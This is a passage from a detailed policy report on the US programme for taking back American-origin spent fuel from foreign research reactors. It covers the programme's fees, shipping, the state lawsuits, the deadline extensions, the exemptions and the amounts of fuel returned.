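| Canada | $1.6 million | 11 kg | $145,000 |
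| Taiwan | $1.6 million | 27 kg | $59,000 |
| United Kingdom | $1.5 million | 17 kg | $88,000 |
| Austria | $1.3 million | 74 kg | $18,000 |
| Spain | $0.9 million | 16 kg | $56,000 |
| Total | $97.3 million | 2,273 kg | $43,000 |

Japan, Germany and Sweden paid almost three-quarters of the money. On average, operators paid about $43,000 per kilogram of uranium, roughly ten times the published rate per kilogram of fuel, so uranium probably made up about a tenth of the weight DOE charged for.

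Charging by total mass was especially expensive for HEU operators. An HEU element holds much less uranium than an LEU element that does the same job, but operators also paid for the weight of its cladding and structure. Australia, Canada and the Netherlands had returned only HEU, and they paid between $65,000 and $145,000 per kilogram of uranium. Austria and Denmark, which had returned almost entirely LEU, paid about $18,000. The United Kingdom was an exception, since it had returned only LEU but paid $88,000, perhaps because its fuel contained little uranium for its weight. Even so, HEU owners paid a larger premium per kilogram of uranium than the published 20% gap between HEU and LEU rates suggests.

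DOE estimated that it had spent $116.1 million on the programme over the same period, $18.8 million more than it had collected. Collections therefore covered 84% of its spending. But that spending included the cost of transporting fuel from poorer countries, which the fees were never meant to cover, so the 84% does not measure how much of their own costs rich countries paid. If the transport cost could be separated out, rich countries' fees might turn out to have covered everything DOE had spent so far on their fuel.

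More importantly, the $116.1 million includes only part of what DOE spent running its interim storage facilities. It excludes the costs of keeping the fuel there long term, moving it to a repository and disposing of it permanently, for which DOE still had no operating site. The fees therefore covered less than 84% of the lifetime cost, possibly far less, and nobody could calculate the share without knowing what disposal would cost. Neither the fees nor the costs in this comparison include the operators' own spending on preparation and shipping.

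By publishing a price ceiling, DOE also took on the risk that its costs would rise. Russia avoided this risk in the parallel programme for Russian-origin fuel, in which DOE was the customer. According to DOE officials, Russia would not agree to a fixed fee for spent fuel because its costs might rise. Russia estimated $5.7 million for the first shipment, from Uzbekistan, including transport, security, storage and a management fee. The published price let operators in the American programme budget, but DOE did not change it until 2012, although its costs were rising.

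### Should HEU have been cheaper to return?

In November 2004 GAO recommended that DOE consider incentives for returning HEU, including lower fees for high-income countries. It also recommended that DOE evaluate higher fees for LEU, as long as these would not discourage conversion or the return of HEU, or put an unmanageable burden on the reactors. DOE agreed with both recommendations.

The argument for charging less to take back HEU is that the programme existed mainly to recover it. Lowering the fee would also have cost fairly little for a government worried about nuclear terrorism. The three countries that returned only HEU together paid about $97,000 a kilogram. GAO treated the 914 kilograms of HEU recovered by 2004 as enough for about 20 weapons, or roughly 46 kilograms each. By this rough estimate, waiving the fee entirely would have cost DOE about $4.4 million per weapon's worth of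 fuel.

A lower fee could have influenced only four of the 11 countries that GAO found had no plans to return all their American HEU: Austria, Israel, Japan and South Korea. The other seven were outside the high-income group and would have paid no fee anyway. One Austrian university wanted to return its HEU but lacked the money for transport, so a lower fee would have solved only part of its problem.

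A general fee cut would also have lowered the price for operators who were willing to pay the existing rates. Japan had already returned 537 kilograms of HEU at those rates. A large discount would also have rewarded operators for keeping their HEU, while those who had converted years earlier went on paying for their LEU.

GAO had a better case for raising the LEU fee. DOE was planning to extend the programme by five or ten years, and most of the extra fuel would be LEU. With a ten-year extension and no change in policy, the 1996 rates would have lasted 23 years. GAO argued that DOE had never intended to accept LEU indefinitely for less than the full cost of disposal. Operators that had converted their reactors to LEU could also probably have paid somewhat more without changing their plans, because many had nowhere else to send the fuel.

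That last point also makes the higher fee look less fair, because these operators had lost their alternative by converting. If DOE had taken advantage of this to charge them much more, operators still running on HEU might have concluded that converting would expose them to the same treatment. GAO's conditions were meant to prevent this, but GAO did not say how large an increase would be too much.

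When NNSA raised its fees in 2012, more than seven years later, it followed this advice only in part. It raised the LEU fee first, as GAO had suggested, but it never lowered the HEU fee and eventually doubled it. In its notice, NNSA justified the increase by its costs and did not explain why the HEU fee should go up later than the LEU fee. The two-year delay gave HEU owners a reason to return their fuel sooner, whether or not NNSA intended it.

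DOE could have targeted discounts more precisely by using its power to adjust the fee in individual contracts. It could have given a discount to an operator who was short of money without giving Japan the same discount. This is close to what the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency official had suggested in 1982, and it would have suited obstacles that differed from reactor to reactor. But a discount could only reduce what an operator owed DOE, and a high-income operator would still have had to pay for the ship.

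## How was the fuel shipped and stored, and who in the United States objected?

Ships carried most of the fuel to a naval weapons station near Charleston, South Carolina, and trains or trucks took it to storage at Savannah River or in Idaho. Radiation outside the casks was well below the legal limit. DOE had more trouble with the states that had to store the fuel than with shipping it. South Carolina sued twice and lost both cases, while Idaho won a settlement that later let it keep out the program's TRIGA fuel. DOE expected to move the fuel from both states to a permanent repository, but one has still not been built.

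### From the reactor to the storage site

A return began with a contract between DOE and the reactor's operator, and specialists then had to inspect the site. Before a Venezuelan return in 2026, for example, a team from Savannah River's contractor visited the reactor to check the equipment, the local rules and "whether everything would fit", according to Savannah River Site's *SRS Supports NNSA in Landmark Venezuelan Fuel Receipt Mission*.

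The fuel also had to cool before shipping, because each shipping cask design has a minimum cooling time and limits on the radioactivity and uranium-235 it may hold. This is partly why DOE accepted shipments for three years after the deadline for removing eligible fuel from reactors. NNSA expected operators to do any cutting, cladding removal or canning in their own countries.

Workers then loaded the fuel into a Type B cask, which international rules require for highly radioactive cargo. Between 2004 and July 2017, 71 casks arrived from countries other than Japan, and 45 of them were NAC-LWT models, according to the Department of Energy's 2019 analysis of the programme. Technicians measured the radiation outside each cask before it left the foreign reactor or port, and again at Charleston.

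In 1996 DOE assumed an average voyage of 21 days at 15 knots, including three days for stops at other ports. It later decided that 12 knots was more realistic. At that speed a ship from Yokohama takes about 33 days to reach Charleston through the Panama Canal, or 53 days around the Cape of Good Hope. The ships were civilian because DOE saw no security need for warships.

The weapons station is about 40 kilometres north of Charleston and has its own deep-water piers and railway. At two recent arrivals for which NNSA had records, workers took about 25 minutes to lift a cask off the ship, compared with the 60 minutes assumed in 1996. Eight to eleven inspectors were on the dock, more than the five DOE had expected.

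DOE preferred rail for the last leg because people near the ports had asked for it. Fuel from Canada came overland. Aluminium-based fuel went to Savannah River, which stored it under water, mostly in L-Basin, a pool that had served one of the site's old production reactors. TRIGA fuel is more robust, and DOE planned to keep it in dry storage in Idaho. Only ten of the programme's first 212 shipments went to Idaho, according to Galan and Jackson.

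### Who owned the fuel at sea?

Under the 1996 decision, the United States took title to the fuel once workers had unloaded it at an American port, or at the border if it came overland from Canada. The Department of Energy saw no advantage in taking title sooner. If it did so at the reactor, it could be liable for an accident in the operator's country or on the high seas. It also decided against taking title at the edge of American territorial waters, because a storm might affect when a ship crossed the line.

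Ownership of the fuel mattered during shipping because it affected insurance. The Price-Anderson Act, the US law on compensation for nuclear accidents, covers these shipments automatically inside the United States, but elsewhere only if the United States owns the material or has it under contract. DOE could not find shipowners willing to carry fuel from poorer countries without that cover. This was one reason the United States allowed title to those countries' fuel to pass to it earlier from July 1996. Operators in high-income countries could still buy enough insurance.

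By 2008 some of them could not, because their insurers had begun to demand extra cover, which cost about $50,000 for each operator in a shipment. The operator of one reactor in a high-income country had refused to join a shipment unless it was reimbursed. In August 2008 the Department of Energy extended early transfer to countries of any income, case by case, so that title could pass as soon as the loaded cask left the reactor site. The head of NNSA had to approve each early transfer personally.

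The insurance bill was small, no more than the DOE fee on about 11 kilograms of HEU fuel at the rates then in force, but many of the smaller reactors belonged to universities and research institutes with no budget for it. DOE therefore accepted a liability it had refused in 1996, so that the cost of insurance would not stop reactors from returning their HEU.

### How radioactive were the casks?

The legal limit on radiation dose is 10 millirem an hour at 2 metres from the cask. The average American receives about 311 millirem a year from natural sources. In 1996 DOE calculated the effects of the shipments at that limit and at one-tenth of it, the level that matched its experience up to then. NNSA later compared those assumptions with measurements from real shipments.

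| Casks received | Measurement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to April 2004 | Doses from radiation outside the casks | About 40 times lower than under the 1996 assumptions |
| August 2004 to September 2008 | Average of 4.1 millirem an hour at the cask surface | About 17 times lower than assumed in 1996 |
| 2004 to July 2017 | Average of about 1 millirem an hour, 2 metres from the shipping container | About 10 times lower than the legal limit |

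NNSA measured something different each time, so the shrinking ratios down the table do not mean that the casks became more radioactive. The last result is no lower than the smaller of DOE's two 1996 figures. DOE had overestimated only in that it also planned for casks at the legal limit.

At 1 millirem an hour, a dock worker who stood 2 metres away for an hour would receive about as much radiation as a person gets from natural sources in 28 hours. At the legal limit, the worker would receive nearly 12 days' worth in the same hour. DOE required its shippers to replace any worker who might approach 100 millirem in a year. All of this concerns routine handling, whereas much of the public worry was about accidents and attacks.

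### Hearings, and the port of Concord

The 17 hearings on the draft environmental statement took place near the candidate ports and storage sites and in Washington. At the hearings and in about 5,040 written comments, people asked about terrorism, a cask lost at sea, severe fires on board and whether the ports could cope with an emergency. DOE responded by adding a study of sabotage to the final statement and re-examining its analysis of ship fires. DOE also chose military ports, which the public strongly preferred.

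That choice led to a dispute in California. DOE planned to bring about 5% of the fuel through the Concord Naval Weapons Station in the San Francisco Bay area. Local officials and residents objected that the port was close to a large population and at risk from earthquakes. They also complained that their towns would have to pay for police and emergency services. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California and other politicians wrote to DOE about its plans.

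DOE kept Concord on the list but said it expected only five shipments there in 13 years. It offered to reimburse local agencies for their extra costs, or to supply the people and equipment itself, and it agreed to plan each route with state, tribal and local officials. The offer addressed the complaint about money, but on earthquakes and the size of the nearby population DOE only referred people to its environmental statement. By 2019 NNSA planned to send all later overseas shipments through Charleston, including any TRIGA fuel for Idaho.

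### South Carolina's two lawsuits

South Carolina filed its first lawsuit on 9 September 1994. Two ships were then crossing the Atlantic with 153 of the 409 fuel elements that DOE had approved for urgent relief. The state argued that DOE had to complete a full environmental impact statement, rather than the shorter assessment it had done, before bringing them in. Four days later a federal judge barred the fuel from entering the country.

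The judge's opinion, reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter's *South Carolina ex rel. Campbell v. O'Leary* (1995), rested partly on how long the fuel would stay. He expected it to remain in South Carolina for at least 15 years and saw almost no chance that anyone would ship it back to Europe if the state won later. He also doubted that the matter was urgent. In its draft assessment of February 1994, DOE had written that all the foreign operators could store their fuel safely without American help but that many did not want to, a passage it deleted from the final version. The deleted passage casts some doubt on DOE's claim that Europe had no time to build storage, although operators able to store fuel safely may still have lacked a licence to do so.

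The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the ban on the two ships after ten days. In January 1995 the district court barred any further shipments, but the Fourth Circuit overturned that order later that year. Only 157 of the 409 elements were still to come, because another 99 had turned out not to meet DOE's test of urgency.

In *South Carolina ex rel. Campbell v. O'Leary* (1995), the Fourth Circuit judges disagreed about whether DOE could treat the 409 urgent fuel elements separately from its plan to accept about 24,000. Federal rules forbid an agency to split a large project into pieces so that each looks harmless. The majority said DOE could treat them separately because Savannah River had about 1,400 free storage spaces, enough for the urgent fuel, while the larger plan would need a new facility that might be in another part of the country. Taking the urgent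 fuel would fill the existing space in January 1999 instead of May 1999.

Judge Donald Russell dissented, writing that the urgent fuel and the later fuel differed only in timing, because both were of the same type, came from the same reactors and would go to the same site. DOE's announcement of 1 June 1995, before the ruling, that any aluminium-based foreign fuel would go to Savannah River supports his argument. Russell also objected that the United States would have to keep whatever it accepted. The British plant at Dounreay required its customers to take their reprocessed material back, but DOE had no such clause.

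South Carolina sued again in July 1996, this time over the full environmental statement and the use of L-Basin. The state had good evidence against using the basin. A DOE working group had listed L-Basin among five facilities with "significant vulnerabilities", and a 1994 DOE plan had called for removing all the fuel from it by 1999. A federal safety board had warned of corroding fuel, poor leak detection and weak protection against earthquakes.

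The judge dismissed the case in December 1996, with some reluctance. He wrote in *South Carolina ex rel. Beasley v. O'Leary* (D.S.C. 1996) that the state "may well be correct" that DOE had only ever seriously considered bringing the fuel to the United States. But environmental law required DOE only to take a hard look at the consequences and disclose them, which it had done in nine volumes. The law gave South Carolina a right to be informed and consulted, but no way to refuse the fuel.

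### Idaho's settlement

Idaho did better because it had already won something in court. In 1993 a federal judge there forced DOE to re-examine its storage of spent fuel in the state. DOE and the Navy, which also sent its spent fuel to Idaho, settled the dispute in October 1995. The agreement, published as the Department of Energy's *Settlement Agreement* (1995), set these terms:

- DOE could send at most 61 casks of foreign research reactor fuel to Idaho by the end of 2000, and only after the Energy Secretary certified that national security and nonproliferation required it.
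- After 2000, it could send no more than 55 tonnes of its spent fuel from all sources, and normally no more than 20 truckloads a year until a repository or storage site opened elsewhere.
- It had to remove all spent fuel from the state by 1 January 2035, apart from fuel kept for testing.
- If it missed a deadline, Idaho could suspend its spent fuel shipments.

The numerical limits were well above what the acceptance programme needed. In 2019 NNSA expected only 28 casks of foreign TRIGA fuel over the programme's life to 2029, fewer than half the number Idaho had allowed by 2000. The power to suspend shipments had much more effect. DOE had promised to finish treating a stock of liquid radioactive waste at the Idaho site by the end of 2012, but missed the deadline. It also fell behind on removing other waste, largely because accidents had closed the disposal site in New Mexico. Idaho responded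 by prohibiting shipments of spent fuel, according to the Idaho Governor's Office (2019).

None of that waste was related to foreign reactors, yet an operator with TRIGA fuel could meet all of DOE's conditions and still have nowhere to send it. In October 2019 Galan and Jackson wrote that Idaho could not receive TRIGA fuel and that the prohibition might continue for the foreseeable future.

Idaho has since relaxed the ban for particular purposes. In November 2019 it agreed to allow in small amounts of power station fuel for research again, provided DOE made progress with the waste. Idaho National Laboratory's *Research Quantities of Commercial Nuclear Fuel* records that 25 fuel rods arrived under that agreement in 2023. In April 2025 the state agreed to another waiver, for one cask of power station fuel and small amounts of spent fuel from American university reactors, some of which were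 running out of permitted storage.

By April 2026 DOE was preparing to bring TRIGA fuel from Penn State University to Idaho, which had not received any in decades, according to Nuclear News' *Idaho to receive spent TRIGA fuel from Penn State* (2026). The Idaho Governor's Office's announcement, *Idaho and Trump Administration sign agreement to support U.S. nuclear energy future* (2025), refers only to "domestic university reactors", so the waiver probably does not help a foreign TRIGA operator.

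### No permanent destination

DOE told South Carolina in 1996 that it would not leave the fuel in pools indefinitely. It promised to develop a way to prepare aluminium-based fuel for burial without reprocessing, and to start using that method by 2000 if possible. If the method was late, DOE might dissolve some of the fuel in F Canyon, a chemical plant at Savannah River, and dilute the uranium early in the process so that the plant never produced separated HEU.

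The Department of Energy (2000) compared ways to treat, package and store about 68 tonnes of spent fuel at Savannah River, including up to 28 tonnes that it expected from foreign and domestic research reactors by 2035. In 2019, according to Galan and Jackson, DOE was still reviewing what to ultimately do with returned material. By 2026 the plan at Savannah River was chemical separation in another plant, H Canyon. DOE had treated this kind of processing as a last resort in 1996, although South Carolina's governor had urged it in 1995 to make chemical separation the preferred method.

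Processing still leaves highly radioactive waste that needs a repository. In 1996, DOE planned to turn this waste into glass and keep it at Savannah River until a repository opened. In 1982, Congress had ordered the government to develop one, and DOE's candidate was Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The government later cancelled that project, as Exchange Monitor's *Idaho, DOE announce 'targeted waiver' of settlement agreement* noted. DOE is still committed to removing all spent fuel from Idaho by 2035. Its 1996 study covered storing the foreign fuel for up to 40 years, or until about 2036.

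### From waste to reactor fuel

The uranium in the fuel has meanwhile become more valuable, because HALEU for new reactor designs is in short supply in the United States and returned HEU is one possible source. H Canyon is the country's only operating production-scale plant that can separate uranium from highly radioactive fuel. Savannah River Site says H Canyon will recover HEU from the Venezuelan fuel and convert it to HALEU for advanced reactors.

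Diluting a small amount of HEU produces a much larger amount of lower-enriched uranium. Each kilogram of recovered uranium yields (*h* − *d*) ÷ (*p* − *d*) kilograms of product, where *h* is the enrichment of the recovered uranium, *d* is the enrichment of the uranium used to dilute it, and *p* is the enrichment of the product. Suppose the plant recovers uranium that still contains 70% uranium-235 and mixes it with natural uranium, at 0.7%, to make HALEU at 19.75%. Each kilogram then yields 69.3 ÷ 19.05, or about 3.6 kilograms. Spent LEU fuel offers no such gain because it started at just under 20% and has since burned some of its uranium-235.

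DOE once opposed reprocessing in Europe because it put separated HEU back on the market. H Canyon also recovers HEU, but the US government controls the plant and the uranium, and dilutes the HEU before anyone else can use it. The resulting HALEU will go into commercial use, so how much safer this is depends on whether uranium enriched to just under 20% could make a bomb, which is disputed.

On 7 May 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced that it had brought 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from Japan, its largest international shipment of uranium ever (*U.S. Secures Largest-Ever HALEU Shipment to Power American Nuclear Industry*, 2026). That is about a quarter of the weight of uranium it expected from the whole acceptance programme. The material came from the Fast Critical Assembly, a Japanese research facility that has shut down. Physicists use critical assemblies to study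 how a reactor core behaves. These run at almost no power and burn very little of their fuel, so the shipment was not spent fuel in the ordinary sense. NNSA's photographs show technicians packing the uranium at a table, which would be impossible with fuel fresh from an ordinary research reactor.

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee will turn this uranium into a form that American companies can use. Spent fuel must first be dissolved behind heavy shielding, but this uranium does not need H Canyon, so its value is a poor guide to the value of spent fuel. Japan had already sent the assembly's HEU and plutonium to the United States by 2016. Exchange Monitor reports that H Canyon has begun dissolving the plutonium fuel, which required workers to replace a dissolver. Japan sent money along with the plutonium fuel, but NNSA did not say whether either country paid for the HALEU.

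## Why was the deadline extended, and what is still accepted?

DOE first planned to stop taking foreign fuel in May 2009. It moved that date to May 2019, mainly because of delays to a new LEU fuel that operators could have sent for reprocessing. Since May 2019, operators have been able to return fuel only under an exemption, which NNSA considers case by case and can grant until 12 May 2029. NNSA gives priority to HEU, but it has also agreed to take up to 2,100 more fuel elements from Japan.

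### The two deadlines of 1996

Operators had to take fuel out of the reactor by 12 May 2006, ten years after the programme began, and the Department of Energy (DOE) had to receive it by 12 May 2009. Fuel removed after the first deadline was not eligible, even if it could arrive before the second. DOE added the three years to let the last fuel lose some of its radioactivity and to leave time for arranging ships and for delays.

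2006 was the more important date for operators who planned to keep their reactors running, because every fuel element discharged after it had to go somewhere else. The Department of Energy had set a definite end date to push countries into arranging their own disposal. In 2004 it repeated that it had never intended the programme as "a fuel management solution for all research reactors in perpetuity".

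According to GAO, DOE had expected operators to turn to commercial reprocessing or to disposal sites in their own countries by 2009. A country with one small reactor was unlikely to build a disposal site, so reprocessing was more realistic for many. But in 1996 no foreign plant would take the standard LEU fuel. DOE had set a date for operators that had converted to LEU to leave the programme before they had anywhere else to send their fuel, and was relying on a new fuel to solve the problem in time.

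### Why the new fuel was late

The French plant at La Hague would have had to change its process significantly to remove the silicon from standard silicide fuel, so DOE and its partners worked on a uranium-molybdenum alloy that the plant could process. The alloy could also hold more uranium in the same space. This was important for 31 reactors worldwide that still used HEU and could not run on any existing LEU fuel.

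DOE pursued two versions of the fuel. Dispersion fuel consists of small spheres of the alloy scattered through a thin layer of aluminium, while monolithic fuel is a thin solid sheet of the alloy. Researchers had planned to qualify a dispersion fuel for use in 2001, after trials in a reactor at Petten in the Netherlands. A patent problem delayed the work in 2000, and in 2003 the fuel failed in tests in Russia, Belgium and France.

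Officials at Argonne National Laboratory, which led the work, told GAO that these were the worst failures they had seen in fuel development. They were considering whether to recommend cancelling dispersion fuel. Early tests of monolithic fuel had gone well, but neither fuel would be ready before 2010, by which time the programme would have closed. Argonne had no third fuel in development.

### The petition and the extension

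In *The United States Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Acceptance Program*, DOE staff reported that more operators were asking for the deadline to be extended (Messick, Thrower and Wade, 2003). They wrote that DOE still had no plans for an extension and urged operators to arrange their shipments as soon as possible.

A group of operators petitioned the Energy Secretary on 15 October 2003 (Messick and Taylor, 2005, *The United States Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Acceptance Program*). They feared that the programme would end before the new fuel arrived, leaving them no way to dispose of their spent fuel. In April 2004 Secretary Spencer Abraham ordered a review of a possible extension and moved the programme to NNSA.

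The Department of Energy's *Revision of the Record of Decision for a Nuclear Weapons Nonproliferation Policy* (2004), published that December, extended both deadlines by ten years. The department had also considered a five-year extension.

| Decision | Fuel must leave the reactor by | DOE must receive it by |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | 12 May 2006 | 12 May 2009 |
| December 2004 | 12 May 2016 | 12 May 2019 |
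| Exemption policy of December 2016 | A date NNSA sets for each exemption | 12 May 2029 at the latest |

DOE did not explain why it preferred ten years to five. But a five-year extension would have ended in May 2011 for fuel still in reactors, only months after the new fuel was due, leaving operators almost no time to buy it and convert their reactors.

DOE made the decision about seven months after Abraham's order. It had needed more than seven years to replace the policy that lapsed for HEU in 1988. It moved faster this time partly because it kept total fuel within the 1996 limit, so it could rely on the 1996 environmental study. The one new restriction was that after 2010 DOE would take damaged fuel and leftovers from isotope production only if H Canyon was still available to treat them.

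DOE also noted that it had received only about 35% of the fuel it had expected. Some reactors had used their fuel more slowly than forecast, the new LEU fuels were late, and some operators had arranged to have their fuel processed elsewhere. DOE had set the deadline to encourage such alternatives, although reprocessing HEU fuel was the one it least wanted. By 2004, La Hague had also begun to accept limited quantities of silicide fuel. This gave operators who had converted to LEU slightly more choice than when DOE set the deadline, but they could not all rely on La Hague.

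### Did the extension encourage conversion?

Government Executive reported in April 2004 that some experts expected an extension to make operators more likely to convert, while others thought it could discourage them.

Officials at DOE and the State Department argued for an extension, telling GAO that closing the programme would penalise operators whom the United States had persuaded to convert, because some of them used fuel that only the United States would take. Closing it would presumably also have made operators still using HEU less willing to convert.

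The argument against the extension was that operators with ten more years to return HEU fuel would have less reason to convert their reactors soon. The 1996 rules also let operators return HEU without converting if they planned to close their reactors while the policy was in force, so a later end date may have let them use HEU for up to ten more years.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who later co-wrote the *Science* paper on HALEU, doubted that security could justify taking more LEU (Lyman 2004, *Extending the Foreign Spent Fuel Acceptance Program*). He also warned that the original limits came from a delicate negotiation among many parties, and that DOE still had no way to treat and dispose of the fuel it already had. He wanted any extension to set criteria based on the threat the material posed.

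In 2004, the approaching deadline did not appear to be making operators convert. GAO counted 20 foreign reactors that used American HEU and could have switched to an existing LEU fuel. Fourteen of them had no plans to convert, though they had less than two years left to discharge eligible fuel. Their operators generally had enough HEU in stock and either lacked the money to convert or did not want to spend it, and the disposal deadline did not lower that cost. Some may have been counting on an extension.

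The extension clearly helped in at least one case. Jamaica's small research reactor held its original HEU core until 2015, when NNSA helped remove it and convert the reactor to LEU, as Galan and Jackson describe. Under the dates set in 1996, that core would have been nine years too late to be accepted.

Much of the later benefit went to operators returning LEU. Peru, which had never received American HEU, sent fuel back in 2017. Greece and Portugal, which had already returned their HEU, shipped their last LEU together in March 2019. McMaster University in Canada made the final shipment under the ordinary rules that April. DOE therefore kept its side of the bargain with the Greek and Portuguese operators, although Lyman's question about the security value of taking LEU applies to all four countries.

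The extension probably did more to support conversion than to delay it. That judgement is tentative because nobody knows what the 14 operators without plans would have done if the programme had closed in 2009. But DOE was too optimistic about the new fuel. In 2021, more than ten years after that fuel was due, the United States was still considering a request to export HEU to a research reactor in France.

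### Exemptions after 2019

The head of NNSA signed the Policy on Exemptions on 22 December 2016, seven months after the last date for discharging eligible fuel. NNSA did not offer another general extension. An operator now has to show a "clear justification" for returning fuel, and the Department of Energy lists three examples of what could count:

- A reactor that used HEU has closed or converted to LEU.
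- There is a clear nonproliferation reason, such as removing a significant amount of HEU or separated plutonium.
- The operator met the programme's conditions before the 2019 deadline but could not finish shipping for reasons outside its control.

NNSA decides how long each exemption lasts, in consultation with the DOE office that manages the storage sites. It considers how committed the country is to the programme's aims, any technical problems with converting or closing the reactor, and whether transport and American storage are available. It also considers the amount and purity of the material, how vulnerable it is, and what will finally happen to the fuel. This is closer to the threat-based approach that Lyman wanted than to the general right of return that operators had before.

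The older conditions still apply, and only fuel that was already eligible can receive an exemption. In practice, an operator's chances of getting one depend heavily on the type of fuel.

| Material | Position since 12 May 2019 |
|---|---|
| Eligible HEU from a reactor that closes or converts | Strong case for an exemption |
| LEU from a reactor that converted long ago | Weak case, unless something outside the operator's control delayed shipment |
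| Aluminium-based fuel from five Japanese reactors | Up to 2,100 elements under an agreement of 2014 |
| Gap material, which DOE added in 2009 | Exemption possible |
| TRIGA fuel | Exemption possible, but only if Idaho can take the fuel |

The Idaho condition may already have affected Austria. In 2012 DOE assessed a plan to take back all the TRIGA fuel from a reactor in Vienna, including its HEU, and send up to 88 used but serviceable LEU elements in exchange, which Austria would return around 2025. But as of a 2019 NNSA review, Idaho had received no foreign research reactor fuel since 2012, and the waiver Idaho agreed to in 2025 covers university reactors in the United States. If the exchange went ahead as planned, the LEU elements may have to stay in Vienna.

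### The agreement with Japan

Japan obtained better terms than the general policy offers. DOE and Japan's science ministry signed a statement of intent in March 2014, shortly before the Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague. Under it, Japan would send the United States all the HEU and plutonium from its Fast Critical Assembly by May 2019, and the United States would take up to 2,100 more spent fuel elements from five other Japanese reactors by May 2029.

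The statement refers to an "explicit linkage" between reducing stocks of HEU and plutonium and running the acceptance programme. One of the five reactors, JRR-3, already ran on LEU in 1996 and had no HEU fuel, so its case for an exemption would have been weak on its own. Japan gained ten more years to return fuel like JRR-3's by giving up material that worried the United States much more.

The number of extra elements was also generous. In 1996 DOE expected Japan to return 2,981 aluminium-based elements over the whole programme, and by April 2004 Japan had returned 1,530. If Japan sends all 2,100 extra elements, its total will exceed the original forecast by at least 649. The programme allows this because DOE limits only the overall amount.

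Japan agreed to pay for the spent fuel under the fee policy in force when the statement took effect. This protected Japan from later changes, though the policy already included the increase scheduled for 2016. Japan would receive LEU credits for any of the assembly's HEU that went to the Y-12 complex. The two sides also planned to work together on designing a new Japanese research facility.

Japan had finished removing the HEU and plutonium by 2016, and NNSA cites this as a key example of an aim that merits an exemption. The removal did not need an exemption because it was complete three years before the deadline, so the exemption must mainly concern the spent fuel that Japan could send afterwards. In 2019 NNSA expected that fuel to arrive in 26 casks on up to six voyages. The 2014 statement covered only the assembly's HEU and plutonium, so it did not include the 1.7 tonnes of HALEU that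 reached the United States from the same assembly in 2026.

### Did DOE formally approve the new end date?

DOE does not appear to have published a formal decision to extend the programme to 2029. The statement with Japan made the shipments conditional on an environmental review and on a DOE decision authorising them. NNSA completed the review in April 2019 and found that it needed no new environmental impact statement. But it called the extension a proposal and described what would follow "if NNSA decides to implement" the policy.

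After similar reviews in 2004 and 2009, the Department of Energy published revised decisions in the Federal Register. Its online list of the programme's environmental documents includes the 2004 decision and the 2019 proposal, but no later decision. However, Galan and Jackson wrote in October 2019 that the exemption policy had extended part of the programme to 2029.

NNSA may have regarded the 2016 policy and 2019 review as sufficient. In 1998, DOE had relied on a review to approve a different overland route to Idaho without revising its decision. That change did not extend or expand the programme, but this extension added ten years. The missing decision would matter most if a state challenged a shipment in court, as South Carolina did in the 1990s.

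It is also hard to tell which operators have used exemptions. Canada probably has. In October 2019, five months after the deadline, it was still working with NNSA on two large campaigns to return HEU in spent fuel and in leftovers from isotope production. NNSA had written that spring that Canadian fuel would need an exemption to arrive after May. Galan and Jackson do not say whether NNSA had granted one.

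### The last fuel from Venezuela

In June 2026, Savannah River Site announced that the United States had removed the last HEU from RV-1, a Venezuelan research reactor that was built in the 1960s and closed in 1991. Most of the reactor's used fuel had left in 1999. DOE recorded 56 elements arriving from Venezuela in a single cask by 2004, fewer than half of the 120 it had expected. The remaining material was 20 fuel assemblies of British origin, two fuel plates of US origin and six small samples called coupons.

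Specialists from Savannah River inspected the site in March 2026 and then helped load the cask, which a British ship carried to Charleston. Before the cask arrived, staff at Savannah River had to restart maintenance work, retrain operators and prepare special equipment, which suggests that Savannah River had not handled a similar delivery for some time.

Savannah River Site does not name the legal authority for accepting the fuel or mention the acceptance programme. The 1996 decision probably did not cover the British assemblies, because it applied only to uranium enriched in the United States and the HEU in the assemblies probably came from elsewhere. A British manufacturer could have used American uranium, but in 2004 GAO listed Venezuela among the countries to which the United States had exported LEU but no HEU.

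The Department of Energy's 2009 gap material decision fits better, since it allowed the department to take spent fuel containing HEU from other countries if the fuel posed a serious enough risk. NNSA would also have needed to grant an exemption, because the 2019 deadline had passed. It could have justified one by showing that an HEU reactor had closed or that removing the material served a clear nonproliferation purpose. This is the most likely explanation, but NNSA could have used some other authority.

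The two American plates are easier to classify because they came from a reactor that had closed before 1996, which made them eligible from the start. DOE also covered the costs for Venezuela, among other countries. The plates still stayed behind in 1999 and through both of the programme's deadlines. After the inspectors visited, removing them took about three months.

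## How much fuel came back?

By September 2019, reactor operators had returned 10,606 fuel elements, about 46% of the number DOE had planned for, according to Galan and Jackson. The share was smaller when measured by uranium mass. Operators had returned 5,100 kilograms of uranium by March 2017, about 27% of the 19,200 kilograms planned (Galan and Jackson, 2017, *U.S.-Origin Nuclear Material Removal Program*). That included 1,340 kilograms of HEU, about 27% of the 5,000 kilograms eligible.

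These percentages compare returns with the most DOE was prepared to accept. Operators never promised to send that much, and some of the fuel in DOE's plans never existed.

### Elements, uranium and casks

In April 2019, the Department of Energy compared the fuel it had planned to accept with the fuel that had already arrived plus the fuel it expected from Japan and Canada by May 2029.

| Fuel | Elements | Uranium before use (tonnes) | Casks |
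|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium-based, by sea | 8,859 of 15,068 (59%) | 6.31 of 13.71 (46%) | 258 of 629 (41%) |
| Aluminium-based, overland from Canada | 1,201 of 2,831 (42%) | 0.24 of 4.48 (5%) | 69 of 166 (42%) |
| TRIGA, by sea | 2,502 of 4,940 (51%) | 0.44 of 1.03 (42%) | 28 of 163 (17%) |
| Total | 12,562 of 22,839 (55%) | 6.99 of 19.22 (36%) | 355 of 958 (37%) |

Part of this was still a forecast. Only 277 of the 355 casks had arrived by May 2017.

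Canada explains much of the gap between the share of elements that came back (55%) and the share of uranium (36%). Without Canada, the share of elements is 57% and the share of uranium is 46%. Canada was supposed to supply less than a quarter of the uranium, but it accounts for more than a third of the shortfall.

The reason is the size of Canada's LEU elements. *Foreign Research Reactor Irradiated Nuclear Fuel Inventories Containing HEU and LEU* (Matos, 1994), which DOE used for its plan, forecast 1,570 LEU elements for Canada, with about 2.5 kilograms of uranium each. Elements for Canada's NRU reactor are about 2.75 metres long, three or four times the usual length. The Canadian elements in DOE's 2019 figures average only 0.2 kilograms of uranium each, so few of them can be the heavy LEU ones.

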